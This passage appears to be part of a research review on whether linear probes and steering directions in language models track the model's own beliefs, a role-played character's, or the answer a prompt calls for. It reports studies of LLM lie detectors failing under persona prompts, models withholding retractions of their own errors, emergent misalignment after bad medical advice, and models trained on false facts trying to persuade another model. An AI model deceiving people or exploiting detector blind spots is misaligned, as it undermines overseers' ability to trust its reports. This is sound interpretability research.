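If a probe's score changes correctly in response to relevant evidence, the probe may be measuring a conditional belief. It may also be detecting whether a claim agrees with the prompt, although Schouten and colleagues showed that shifting a premise's activation along the truth direction changes the hypothesis's score. If irrelevant text changes the score, either the probe is picking up something besides belief, or the text changes the model's belief, or both. Schouten and colleagues conclude that attributing beliefs to models on the basis of such probes would be misleading. They used several kinds of probe to reduce the risk that a single faulty method produced the result, but all the probes read the same activations.

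Comparing the probe's score with the model's answers is a useful first check. In Llama-2-7B, the model's output had an E1 of 0.96 and an E2 of 0.90, so irrelevant text affected its answers as well as the probe. This suggests that the problem is in the model, though the real premises changed its output only slightly, which may have inflated the ratios. If the probe's score changed while the model's answers stayed the same in several question formats, the problem would more likely be in the probe.

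A stronger test is to train a new probe on the same statements with no context, with scrambled text and with unrelated text. Each statement keeps its label in all three cases, and training penalises differences between its scores. Researchers can then test the probe on new kinds of irrelevant text. If it is accurate and stable, and still responds to relevant premises, the model had a stable signal that the original probe missed. If no such probe works, the model may be incoherent, or it may encode its belief at another token or in a way that a linear probe can't read.

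Whether the irrelevant text is true also matters. Ravfogel and colleagues found that false sentences before a statement changed pretrained models' predictions of its last word. This fits their explanation of truth directions, since a model that has learned that falsehoods occur together will predict more after the first. If unrelated false sentences lower a probe's score but unrelated true ones don't, the probe is probably tracking the model's predictions about the text rather than its belief about the hypothesis.

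Scrambled premises need a similar control, because the prompt still labels the scrambled text "correct" or "incorrect". Suppose a probe's score rises after random letters labeled correct and falls after the same letters labeled incorrect. The letters are no evidence either way, so the earlier verdict must be affecting the score. Repeating the test with an ordinary passage that contains no verdict, such as the town library description that Li, Wu and colleagues used as a control, would show how much of the effect remains.

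## Whether the score follows the model or the role it plays

A language model told to play a flat-earther will write that the Earth is flat. If a probe then gives "The Earth is a globe" a low score, the model may have changed its belief. But the probe may instead be reading what the character believes, or which answer the prompt calls for. In ordinary prompts these all agree, so separating them takes unusual ones. For a model that believes the Earth is a globe, the score for "The Earth is a globe" should be:

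| Role in the prompt | Probe reads the model's belief | Probe reads the character's belief | Probe reads the answer called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A geography teacher | high | high | high |
| A flat-earther speaking freely | high | low | low |
| A flat-earther giving textbook answers to pass an exam | high | low | high |
| A geography teacher told to reverse every answer | high | high | low |

Most role-play experiments use prompts like the second one, which can't separate the character's belief from the answer called for.

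### Two perspectives in the same activations

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) found that probes can decode both a character's beliefs and an all-knowing observer's. The researchers gave Mistral-7B short stories about characters who do or don't notice a change. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is then true for the observer, but it is true for Noor only if she sees the swap.

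They trained separate linear probes on each attention head, one for the observer's view and one for the character's. Many heads outside the earliest layers encoded the observer's view accurately. For the character's view, the probes on most heads did no better than the baseline, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads encoded both views.

The model also seems to use this information. Without intervention, it correctly answered 33% of questions about what a mistaken character believed. Steering toward "true for the character, false for the observer" raised this to 66%, while steering in random directions had no effect. Accuracy on questions about characters who weren't mistaken fell from 95% to 85%, partly because the model gave more unusable answers.

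Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's view as the model's own belief. Even if they are right, a probe trained only on stories in which Noor sees the swap could track either her view or the observer's, because both views give the same labels. Ordinary training statements, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", have no characters, so training on them doesn't determine which view a probe will track when there are two.

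### Why a truth direction might track the speaker

The small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained gives a reason to expect that even an ordinary truth direction depends on who is speaking. Each training example contained two facts, such as France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo. With probability ρ, both facts were correct; otherwise, random attributes replaced both "Paris" and "Tokyo".

Suppose the model has memorised the facts and has to predict the second attribute. If it ignores the first fact, it can only give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ. If it checks the first fact, it can be nearly certain of the correct attribute after a true one and spread its probability evenly after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, checking lowers the average prediction loss by

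H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The entropy of the true/false label is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even when 99.9% of examples were true, the model eventually developed a linear separation between true and false.

The model compares the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. When the two match, their contributions partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. This step also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true fact.

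Here, a property of the whole example helps prediction, namely whether its source gets things right. In these data, "this statement is true" and "this source is reliable" always have the same label, so the direction could represent either. The two can differ in real text, since careful writers make mistakes and conspiracy theorists get many dates right. But a direction for the reliability of the source would still do well on most tests of truth. Ravfogel and colleagues connect their hypothesis to earlier proposals that models learn to imitate truthful and untruthful personas.

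After two false sentences about the languages people speak, Llama 3 8B was 4.55 times less likely to give the correct ending to a third than after two true ones. Steering the model from "false" toward "true" tended to make the correct ending more likely again.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of annotated articles, 2.09% of events were labelled "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so an accurate report about a cancelled concert would contain several.

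Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked directly for a speaker direction. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. The main direction of variation between the characters' average activations separated the two groups, with the default assistant close to the honest group. Without further training, this direction had some success at detecting deception in five other datasets. So a speaker direction can help detect deception, at least in small models, but this doesn't show that ordinary truth probes rely on it.

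However, a simple reliability direction can't explain every effect of role-play. In the small model, a false first fact makes the correct second attribute no more likely than any other, but it doesn't make one particular wrong attribute more likely. If a probe consistently scores a character's false claims above the truth, the model must also represent which falsehoods that character would assert.

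### Opposite day and longer conversations

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found reversals of this kind, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a logistic regression probe on yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with either "Yes" or "No" placed in the model's turn as the answer. The probe read the activation at that word, so it could score an answer whether or not the model would have chosen it.

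They summarised the results with a margin. For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's raw score from the right answer's, and added up the differences. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −3 on the question about sound, the question contributes 5. A conversation that lowers both scores by 1 leaves the contribution at 5, but one that swaps them changes it to −5. Because the margin is a sum, a few large reversals can make it negative even if most questions keep the right order.

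In the first experiment, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, and two examples followed. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe's margin became negative. An "ethics" probe also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first probe had tracked which behaviour was appropriate, because training a chatbot usually makes factual answers the appropriate ones.

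They therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples, still labelled by the facts, and replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Margins on general facts stayed roughly the same, but margins on questions about each conversation's topic became negative.

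The model's answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either conversation |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

So the retrained probe still largely followed the answers the model would give. The opening table suggests why retraining might not be enough. In an opposite-day prompt, as in the one about the teacher who reverses every answer, the character still knows the facts. Training on opposite-day prompts penalizes a probe for tracking the answer the prompt calls for, but not for tracking what the character believes.

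Several other results suggest that the role matters more than the information in the conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking, which wouldn't happen if the model's belief had changed lastingly. The margin partly recovered after a final exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, clearly presented as fiction, changed the margin very little. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations.

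The reversals didn't depend on who wrote the conversation, since a conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. CCS probes were no more stable, and after a long conversation they often did worse than chance even on general facts.

Some of the questions may also have changed their meaning. Once the model is playing a conscious being, the "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" may refer to that character. "Yes" would then be correct even if what the model represents about language models hadn't changed. General questions about the world don't have this problem, and their results were largely stable. But those questions were also unrelated to the conversation, so either difference could explain the stability.

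### Fifteen historical personas

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about prompts. It used ten historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, it compared 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed with 120 false claims on similar topics that they would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Since both sets are false today, any difference between them should come from the persona.

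A detailed system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character in every test. On the probe's raw scale, claims the character would have believed gained 0.86 relative to claims it would have rejected. But the two groups' scores stayed close together, so the study describes this as a small selective shift. The equivalent shift in Qwen 3 8B was only 0.033 on a scale where the average false training statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

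The study also trained models to adopt these personas, in two ways. One was fine-tuning on 300 answers given in character. The other, called character training, began with a short description of the character's voice and worldview, and included training on the character's descriptions of itself. A separate set of models learned from bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning. On the scale from 0 to 1, the headline shifts toward "true" in Llama were:

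| Training | Claims tested | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | falsehoods the persona would believe | +0.05 |
| Character training | falsehoods the persona would believe | +0.124 |
| Bad medical advice | denials of atrocities and praise for those responsible | +0.28 |

After persona fine-tuning, the model spoke convincingly as the character, but the probe still scored the character's false beliefs lower than true claims from the period. The false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, and the true claims scored 0.86.

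The difference between character training and emergent misalignment is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The 0.124 comes from layer 30, where the original truth probe performed at chance on text in chat format. At layer 56, which the study used for emergent misalignment, character training raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by 0.201 more than that of the falsehoods the persona would have rejected. That result came from a probe retrained on the new model, while the original probe gave 0.04 and the original direction with a new scale gave 0.39.

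More of the shift from emergent misalignment remained when the probes were retrained. For denials of atrocities, it was 0.48 with the original probe and 0.29 with retrained ones, while scores for ordinary factual claims barely changed. Some of the other claims, such as that Stalin was a great leader, are value judgements, so approval may account for part of their shift.

The study's probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, a caveat the study itself includes. This is a serious problem for the prompting results, because Darwin is more likely to make a claim about the aether than one he would have rejected. Likelihood alone could therefore produce the 0.86 gap, in which case the prompt may have changed the model's beliefs even less than the gap suggests, or not at all.

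### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies seem to disagree about whether context alone can change what a model represents as true, but they differ in many other ways:

| | Conversation study | Persona study |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "Yes" or "No" | last token of a statement |
| Chat turn | model's | user's |
| Test items | questions, some about the model itself | self-contained claims about the world |
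| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B |
| Context | several turns on the topic being tested | a persona description, or up to 32 biographical questions and answers |
| Measure | whether right answers outscore wrong ones | how far false claims move toward "true" |

Which token the probe reads could matter a great deal. "Yes" is true or false only as an answer to a question, so the activation over it has to combine the two. That activation may also encode whether the model would give this answer, whereas a user's statement isn't an answer from the model. The chat turn alone is a less likely explanation, because the results in the persona study didn't change significantly when the statements were put in the model's turn.

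The type of question could also explain much of the difference. The persona study's claims contain no "you" or "I", so they mean the same thing whichever persona the model plays.

Length itself seems less important, since the opposite-day prompt reversed the first probe within three turns. The content of the earlier turns may matter more. In the replayed conversations, the model had already made claims about the topic under test, and its later answers had to fit them. The biographical facts in the persona study have little to do with the aether, and even 32 of them made Llama identify as the character only about half the time.

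Larger versions of Gemma changed more, but Llama 3.3 70B is larger still and changed little, so model size alone doesn't explain the results. Differences between model families could.

### True and false answers under the same persona

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the main models of both studies, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, along with the newer Gemma 4 31B. They used 15 personas who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For 1,486 questions, they collected each model's answer as a helpful assistant and its answer in character.

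When each answer keeps its original prompt, all the false answers follow a persona prompt, so a probe can do well just by recognising the prompt. Another test therefore puts both answers after the same persona prompt. The true answer then goes against the role and is less likely as text than the false one, but a probe that follows the model's ordinary belief should still score the true answer higher.

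Many existing probes failed this test. One reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?". Its AUROC on Llama fell from 0.901 with the original prompts to 0.328 with the shared persona prompt. Under the persona prompt, it usually ranked the false answer as more honest. This makes sense if the probe follows the character, since a sincere flat-earther would be lying by calling the Earth a globe.

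von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple true and false statements, their negations, and questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. With the shared persona prompt, it reached an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. The ordinary answer therefore remained readable in Gemma 3 27B, in the model's own turn, while the prompt called for the opposite. So neither the choice of Gemma nor the model's turn is enough to cause the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found.

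The instruction to give wrong answers closely resembles their opposite-day training, yet their probe still reversed. The main remaining differences are the conversation itself, the questions about the model, and the token, since the new probe reads the end-of-turn marker instead of "Yes" or "No". Changing the token can have a large effect. On Llama, with the original prompts, moving a probe trained on plain statements from the last token of the answer to this marker raised its AUROC from 0.628 to 0.900.

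Another test separates a character's belief from the answer the task calls for, as in the example of the flat-earther taking an exam. The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and says that the answer may agree or disagree with her. A probe trained on true and false statements in chat format had an AUROC for the correct answer of 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. The same training method produced a probe that always ranked Nora's answers above the correct ones on Gemma 3 and always ranked them below on Gemma 4. The probe may only have been detecting whether the answer matched the number Nora accepts, but even so, researchers can't assume that a probe that ignores a role in one model will ignore it in another.

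The new probe passed this test on all three models, though it did worst on fictional characters, with an AUROC of 0.693 for a British wizard on Gemma 3. But von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so the results can't show whether the probe tracks the model's belief or the truth. Every conversation also had only one turn.

### An experiment that would decide

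Researchers could test the remaining differences in Gemma 3 27B alone by comparing a one-line flat-earther prompt with a long conversation in which the model gradually comes to defend a flat Earth. In a third condition, the user would make the same claims and the model would reply politely without defending them. Researchers would score claims about the world, such as "The Earth is a globe", and questions about the speaker, such as "Have you seen the edge of the Earth?". They would train each probe on the same facts, including examples with instructions to answer wrongly, and apply it to one of the three tokens used so far.

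If scores reversed only at "Yes" and "No", the probe would probably be detecting which answer the context calls for at those tokens. If they reversed only for questions about "you", the context would have changed whom those questions are about. If scores for plain claims reversed at every token after the long conversation but not after the short prompt, that would be good evidence that context can change what the model represents as true. If that reversal happened only when the model had made the claims itself, the cause would be the role it was playing, not the information in the conversation.

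Scoring unrelated facts would test the reliability account. If the probe tracks whether the speaker is reliable, the gap between its scores for true and false claims about chemistry should also shrink while the model defends a flat Earth. If it tracks this character's views, only scores for claims related to the Earth's shape should change.

Finally, researchers could train a new probe on activations from many such conversations, labeled with the answers the model gives outside them, and test it on new topics and characters. If it worked, the activations would still contain information about the model's ordinary answers while it played a role. If no such probe worked, even with more training data and at other layers, that would be evidence against a single store of beliefs underlying all the roles.

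## Whether the model acts on what the probe reads

A model's beliefs should affect what it does, a requirement Herrmann and Levinstein call "use". Probe accuracy can't establish that a model meets this requirement, because researchers fit the probe's weights and the model's later layers may not respond to the direction the probe reads.

Suppose a later layer computes a weighted sum u·x of the numbers in the activation x. Adding αv to x, where v is a direction and α sets the strength, changes that sum by α(u·v). If u and v are at right angles, the sum stays the same, however well v separates true statements from false ones. A model can carry such unused information because training removes it only if that improves predictions.

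Steering tests whether the model uses the probe's direction, v. It adds αv to the model's activations while the model runs. The direction passes if the model's answers and inferences change as they would if its belief had changed.

### Directions that sort well but steer badly

In the earlier example with formality, logistic regression found the direction (1, −1), which is twice the truth direction, (1, 0), minus the formality direction, (1, 1). Steering along it would therefore make an activation more like that of a true sentence and more like that of an informal one. Steering along the mass-mean direction, (1, 0), would change only the truth component.

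Results from LLaMA-7B are consistent with this. Li and colleagues steered the model while it answered TruthfulQA questions and gave each answer a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness. Informativeness matters because strong steering makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but useless. The score was 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with a random direction. It rose to 33.4% with a CCS direction, 34.8% with a logistic regression direction and 42.3% with a mass-mean direction, each at its best steering strength.

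*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied conflicting instructions, found a larger mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A mass-mean direction with the covariance correction separated the activations best, but steering along it reached only 0.156 on the study's measure of success and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probe directions reached 0.530. In another setting, outputs scored 0.276 on an automatic check even though 98.3% of them were repetition loops, so steering experiments also need a check that the text still makes sense.

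Steering can also work where a readout fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a steering vector for naming a country's capital scored 0.880 in a Llama model, while the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to earlier activations, scored 0.056. A trained probe might have found what the logit lens missed, but failing to read information from an activation is still weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

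Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, and removing the direction tests whether the model needs it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering along one direction reliably changed which language several models wrote in, but removing that direction didn't completely erase the information about language. A belief direction could similarly be one of several with the same function.

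A failure to steer is harder to interpret. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a representation of earlier outcomes in a Gemma model's activations, but steering along it didn't control the model's numerical answers. The model might not use the representation, or might use it in a way that adding a fixed vector doesn't reproduce.

### Why inferences are better evidence than a yes or no

Suppose researchers steer the activation over "The clinic is closed today" toward "true", and the model then says "yes" when asked whether the clinic is closed. The probe's direction may encode belief, or it may just make "yes" more likely. But if the model also becomes more likely to say "no" when asked whether patients can see a doctor there today, a general push toward "yes" can't explain that change. A changed belief should shift the model's answers to many questions about what follows from the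 closure, some toward "yes" and others toward "no".

Spontaneous behaviour can provide similar evidence. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studied retraction, where a model acknowledges an error immediately after making it. Models rarely did this, even for mistakes they could recognise in a separate conversation. A probe trained to predict correctness on unrelated datasets predicted when they would retract. Steering the model toward "incorrect" made retraction more common, and steering it toward "correct" suppressed it.

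Nobody had asked the models for a verdict, so this is better evidence that they use the direction than a flipped answer would be. But the direction could encode expected success, since steering along Jiang and colleagues' value axis also affected whether a model backtracked. The probe's readings also often differed from what the models seemed to know when asked factual questions directly. Even if the readings are beliefs, they may be momentary rather than part of a stable global distribution.

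### Moving a premise and measuring the conclusion

Schouten and colleagues tested inference directly in Llama-2-13B, using the prompts described earlier in which a hypothesis follows premises labelled "correct" or "incorrect". For premises labelled "correct", they shifted the activations at that word and the full stop after it toward "false" in layers 8 to 14. The size of the shift equalled the distance between the average true and false activations. They then applied the probe to the hypothesis, whose activations they had not edited directly.

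Scores fell for hypotheses the premises supported and rose for those the premises contradicted. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for supported hypotheses. The logistic regression direction had a smaller effect than the mass-mean direction and the paper's variant of CCS, in line with the results from LLaMA-7B.

The most informative part of the result is that the scores for the two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions. If attention had only copied the shift from the premise to the hypothesis, both would have scored lower, so the model must have combined the altered premise with some information about how the two sentences relate.

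Ten points is a modest effect, though. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, relabeling the premise from "correct" to "incorrect" in the text lowered the average score of supported hypotheses by 31 to 34 points for probes trained with premises. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that steering reproduces only part of the effect of a denial. One likely reason is that the prompt still contains the word "correct", and the model can draw on other tokens and layers that the intervention didn't change.

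The experiment also doesn't establish what the direction represents. Shifting the activation over "correct" toward "false" may amount to replacing the label with "incorrect", in which case the direction represents what the prompt asserts, whether or not the model believes it. The measured outcome was also another probe score, not an answer or an action. The result is good evidence that the model uses the truth direction for inference within the prompt, but weaker evidence that the direction represents the model's own beliefs.

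### A test of all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads.

| Criterion | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | how well probes detect truth | strong in large models |
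| Use | steering along probe directions | reliable changes in behaviour |
| Coherence | calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | moderate in all models |
| Uniformity | probes trained on diverse data | truth directions consistent across domains |

The results were especially encouraging for single heads, which agrees with an earlier finding by Li and colleagues. In their experiments, the model scored 42.3% on TruthfulQA when they steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, and 35.4% when they steered every head.

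Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts such as minimal functionalism, models can hold propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a stance toward a claim, such as believing, doubting or supposing it. Functionalists identify these attitudes by their causes and effects, and minimal functionalism requires only a basic set of them.

This conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that models have beliefs. A lawyer who accepts a client's innocence for a trial has a propositional attitude without believing the client. So the objection that a representation might be acceptance rather than belief doesn't refute Mendozza and Søgaard, though it would refute anyone who took their results as proof of belief.

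Friedman and Duede describe the general form of such arguments. Researchers list the functions of belief, look for a representation that performs them, and conclude that the model has beliefs if they find one. The conclusion therefore depends on how demanding the list is. A direction that reliably steers the model meets the use criterion, but a direction for assent would meet it too. Training on diverse data can produce a consistent direction by combining several features, as in Ying and colleagues' experiments with truth and lying.

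A probe's scores are hard to read as probabilities mainly because they are only moderately coherent. The results therefore support the premise that models have belief-like states much more strongly than the premise that those states form a single probability distribution.

### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also change a belief by training and then see whether the change reaches the model's behaviour. *Believe It or Not* did this with 24 invented facts in Llama 3.3 70B, from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It compared three methods:

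- a system prompt arguing for the fact, chosen as the most effective of 20
- an editing technique that changes specific associations in the model's weights
- fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the fact is true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages

One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test whether the model used it, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the baking temperature but didn't mention it. These included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one.

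Prompting and document training both affected the model's behavior on these tasks, but editing the weights mostly failed to. Prompting and document training differed when the researchers challenged the implanted fact. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model that it was true. Longer reasoning, of up to 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently weaken the implanted facts in Qwen3-32B.

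A standard truth probe didn't detect this difference. With both methods, it usually scored the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. The study takes the prompted model's abandonment of the claim as a sign that its underlying belief never changed. But a model that learned a claim from one prompt should give it up more readily than a model that learned it from 40,000 documents, even if both were equally confident at first. As with the coin tosses, a probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Challenge tests measure how firm a belief is, so a probe that measures only the degree of belief should give both models the same score.

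The study then used a stricter probe. It implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that it hadn't implanted. It trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. When the model had been trained on synthetic documents, they missed all the false events from after its knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. But detecting a falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be responding to something else. One probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

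The gravity example is a better sign of divided belief. After training, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. If the model applied a single distribution in both tasks, it would not do both, unless it merely accepted the law for the sake of the physics problems.

### Whether probe scores predict commitment

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied similar tests to models that it had trained to play historical characters or to give bad medical advice. It put a false claim in the model's own turn, then had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A separate test asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

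| Training | Shift in probe score toward "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning had the weakest effect of the three on both probe scores and behaviour. Of the other two, character training produced about as much commitment as bad medical advice but less than half the shift in probe score. Part of this mismatch may come from the choice of claims, since the shift of 0.28 covers only claims about atrocities and those responsible, while the behavioural rates in the same row cover 13 kinds of claim.

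Models could also defend falsehoods often because they generally refuse to back down, so the study measured how often the same models defended true claims. The model trained on bad medical advice defended true claims only 35% of the time, compared with 56% for falsehoods. The persona-trained models defended 64.9% of true claims from the character's era but only 14.2% of the character's false beliefs. They often withdrew a false belief while still speaking in character.

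In the persona-trained models, the correlation between a claim's probe score and whether the model defended it averaged 0.21. The rate of defence rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the mean score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. This relationship is weak, though the study may understate it because it sampled each exchange only once and used only falsehoods the character would have believed, which limits how much the scores could vary. The correlation can't show that the probed state caused the defence, since a plausible claim might both score higher and be easier to defend.

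### Decoded beliefs and moves in a grid

An agent's decoded belief should help explain its next action. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The model moved through a 9 × 9 grid shown as text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over 3,194 decisions, probes estimated the probability the model gave each possible location, and whether it had the key and had opened the door. The location probe was a small neural network and the other two were linear.

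To connect these estimates to actions, they also inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is then

R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

where a is the move the model made, g(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that move leads to from s, and E averages over the decoded belief about s. For instance, suppose the decoded belief is 0.7 for cell A and 0.3 for cell B. Moving right is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 1.4. Moving left is worth 0 from A and 1 from B, for an expected value of 0.3. If the model moves left, R is 1.1.

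The model's moves were more consistent with the decoded beliefs after reasoning. The average gap fell from 0.467, when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, to 0.268. But the decoded beliefs became less accurate. The location probe's accuracy on new states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, and accuracy for the key fell from 100% to 89.5%.

Some of the reduction may come from the measure. When a belief spreads over more locations, the expected values of different moves tend to become more similar, which shrinks R even if the model ignores the belief. The inferred values also predict only 29.2% of moves on new states before reasoning, compared with 45.2% after reasoning and 25% for guessing among four moves. A gap computed from such values is weak evidence that the model failed to act on its beliefs.

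Asking the model direct questions avoids the problem of inferring values. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and moved into the wall anyway. In the decisions where it also answered questions about its situation, its preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning. Only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its answers were correct. Most changes in its preferred move therefore had some cause other than a corrected fact about the current state.

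Okcu and colleagues also tried to control the model's moves. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to the last 12 reasoning tokens produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same length. Replacing all the activations there with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Editing the text worked far better. When they added a sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct, the model switched to it whenever its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95.

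These failures don't show that the model ignores its beliefs about the grid, because the edits targeted the choice of move, not the decoded location, key or door. The model could also have recovered its plan from its earlier reasoning, which the edits left unchanged. A direct test would be to change the decoded belief about the key, for example, and check whether the model then goes to collect it.

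### Matched steering along rival directions

Steering along directions other than truth also changes a model's answers, so successful steering doesn't show that a direction represents belief. Steering along the Valence-Assent Axis altered judgements and the arguments for them, and steering along a general truth direction slightly lowered the odds of correct factual answers. A convincing test has to steer along the truth direction and the competing directions, then score inferences where they should produce different results.

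For "The clinic is closed today", steering toward "true", "assent" or "pleasant" should have these effects:

| Question | Belief | General assent | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the clinic closed today? | more "yes" | more "yes" | more "no" |
| Can patients see a doctor there today? | more "no" | more "yes" | more "yes" |
| Do patients have to go elsewhere? | more "yes" | more "yes" | more "no" |

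Researchers would first choose strengths at which each direction changes the answer to the direct question by the same amount, whichever way it moves. They would then use the other two questions to compute

S = average of dΔ

where Δ is the change in the log-odds of "yes", and d is 1 if the changed belief calls for "yes" and −1 if it calls for "no". If every change has size 1, the belief direction scores (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. Assent scores (−1 + 1) / 2 = 0, and pleasantness scores (−1 − 1) / 2 = −1. For "The clinic is open today", pleasantness would score 1 because the good news and the changed belief lead to the same answers. Using equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant claims brings its average to 0, while belief still averages 1.

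Since the directions overlap, a shift along one is also a partial shift along another. With a cosine similarity of 0.64, moving an activation by 1 along the assent direction also moves it by 0.64 along the truth direction. Researchers should repeat the test using only the part of each direction that is at right angles to the other. To show how large a change to expect, they also need to test shifts of the same length in random directions and a prompt that states the claim.

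Steering at the final token before the answer could push the model toward "yes" whatever the question, so the shift should be applied only to the claim. If applying an assent direction there changes all the inferences just as a belief would, the direction works like belief at that point. Varying the stakes, as Friedman and Duede propose, would then help to show whether the model believes the claim or only accepts it.

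Stories can separate the model's beliefs from a character's. Suppose Noor thinks the clinic is open. Changing the model's own belief about whether it is open should change whether the model predicts that she sees a doctor, but not whether it predicts that she sets out. Intervening on a direction that tracks Noor's belief should do the reverse.

Schouten and colleagues' experiment already has part of this design, because supported and contradicted hypotheses should move in opposite directions. Researchers could repeat it with sentiment, assent and likelihood directions, and score the model's answers as well as the probe's output. This would show whether the truth direction affects inference in a way the other three don't.
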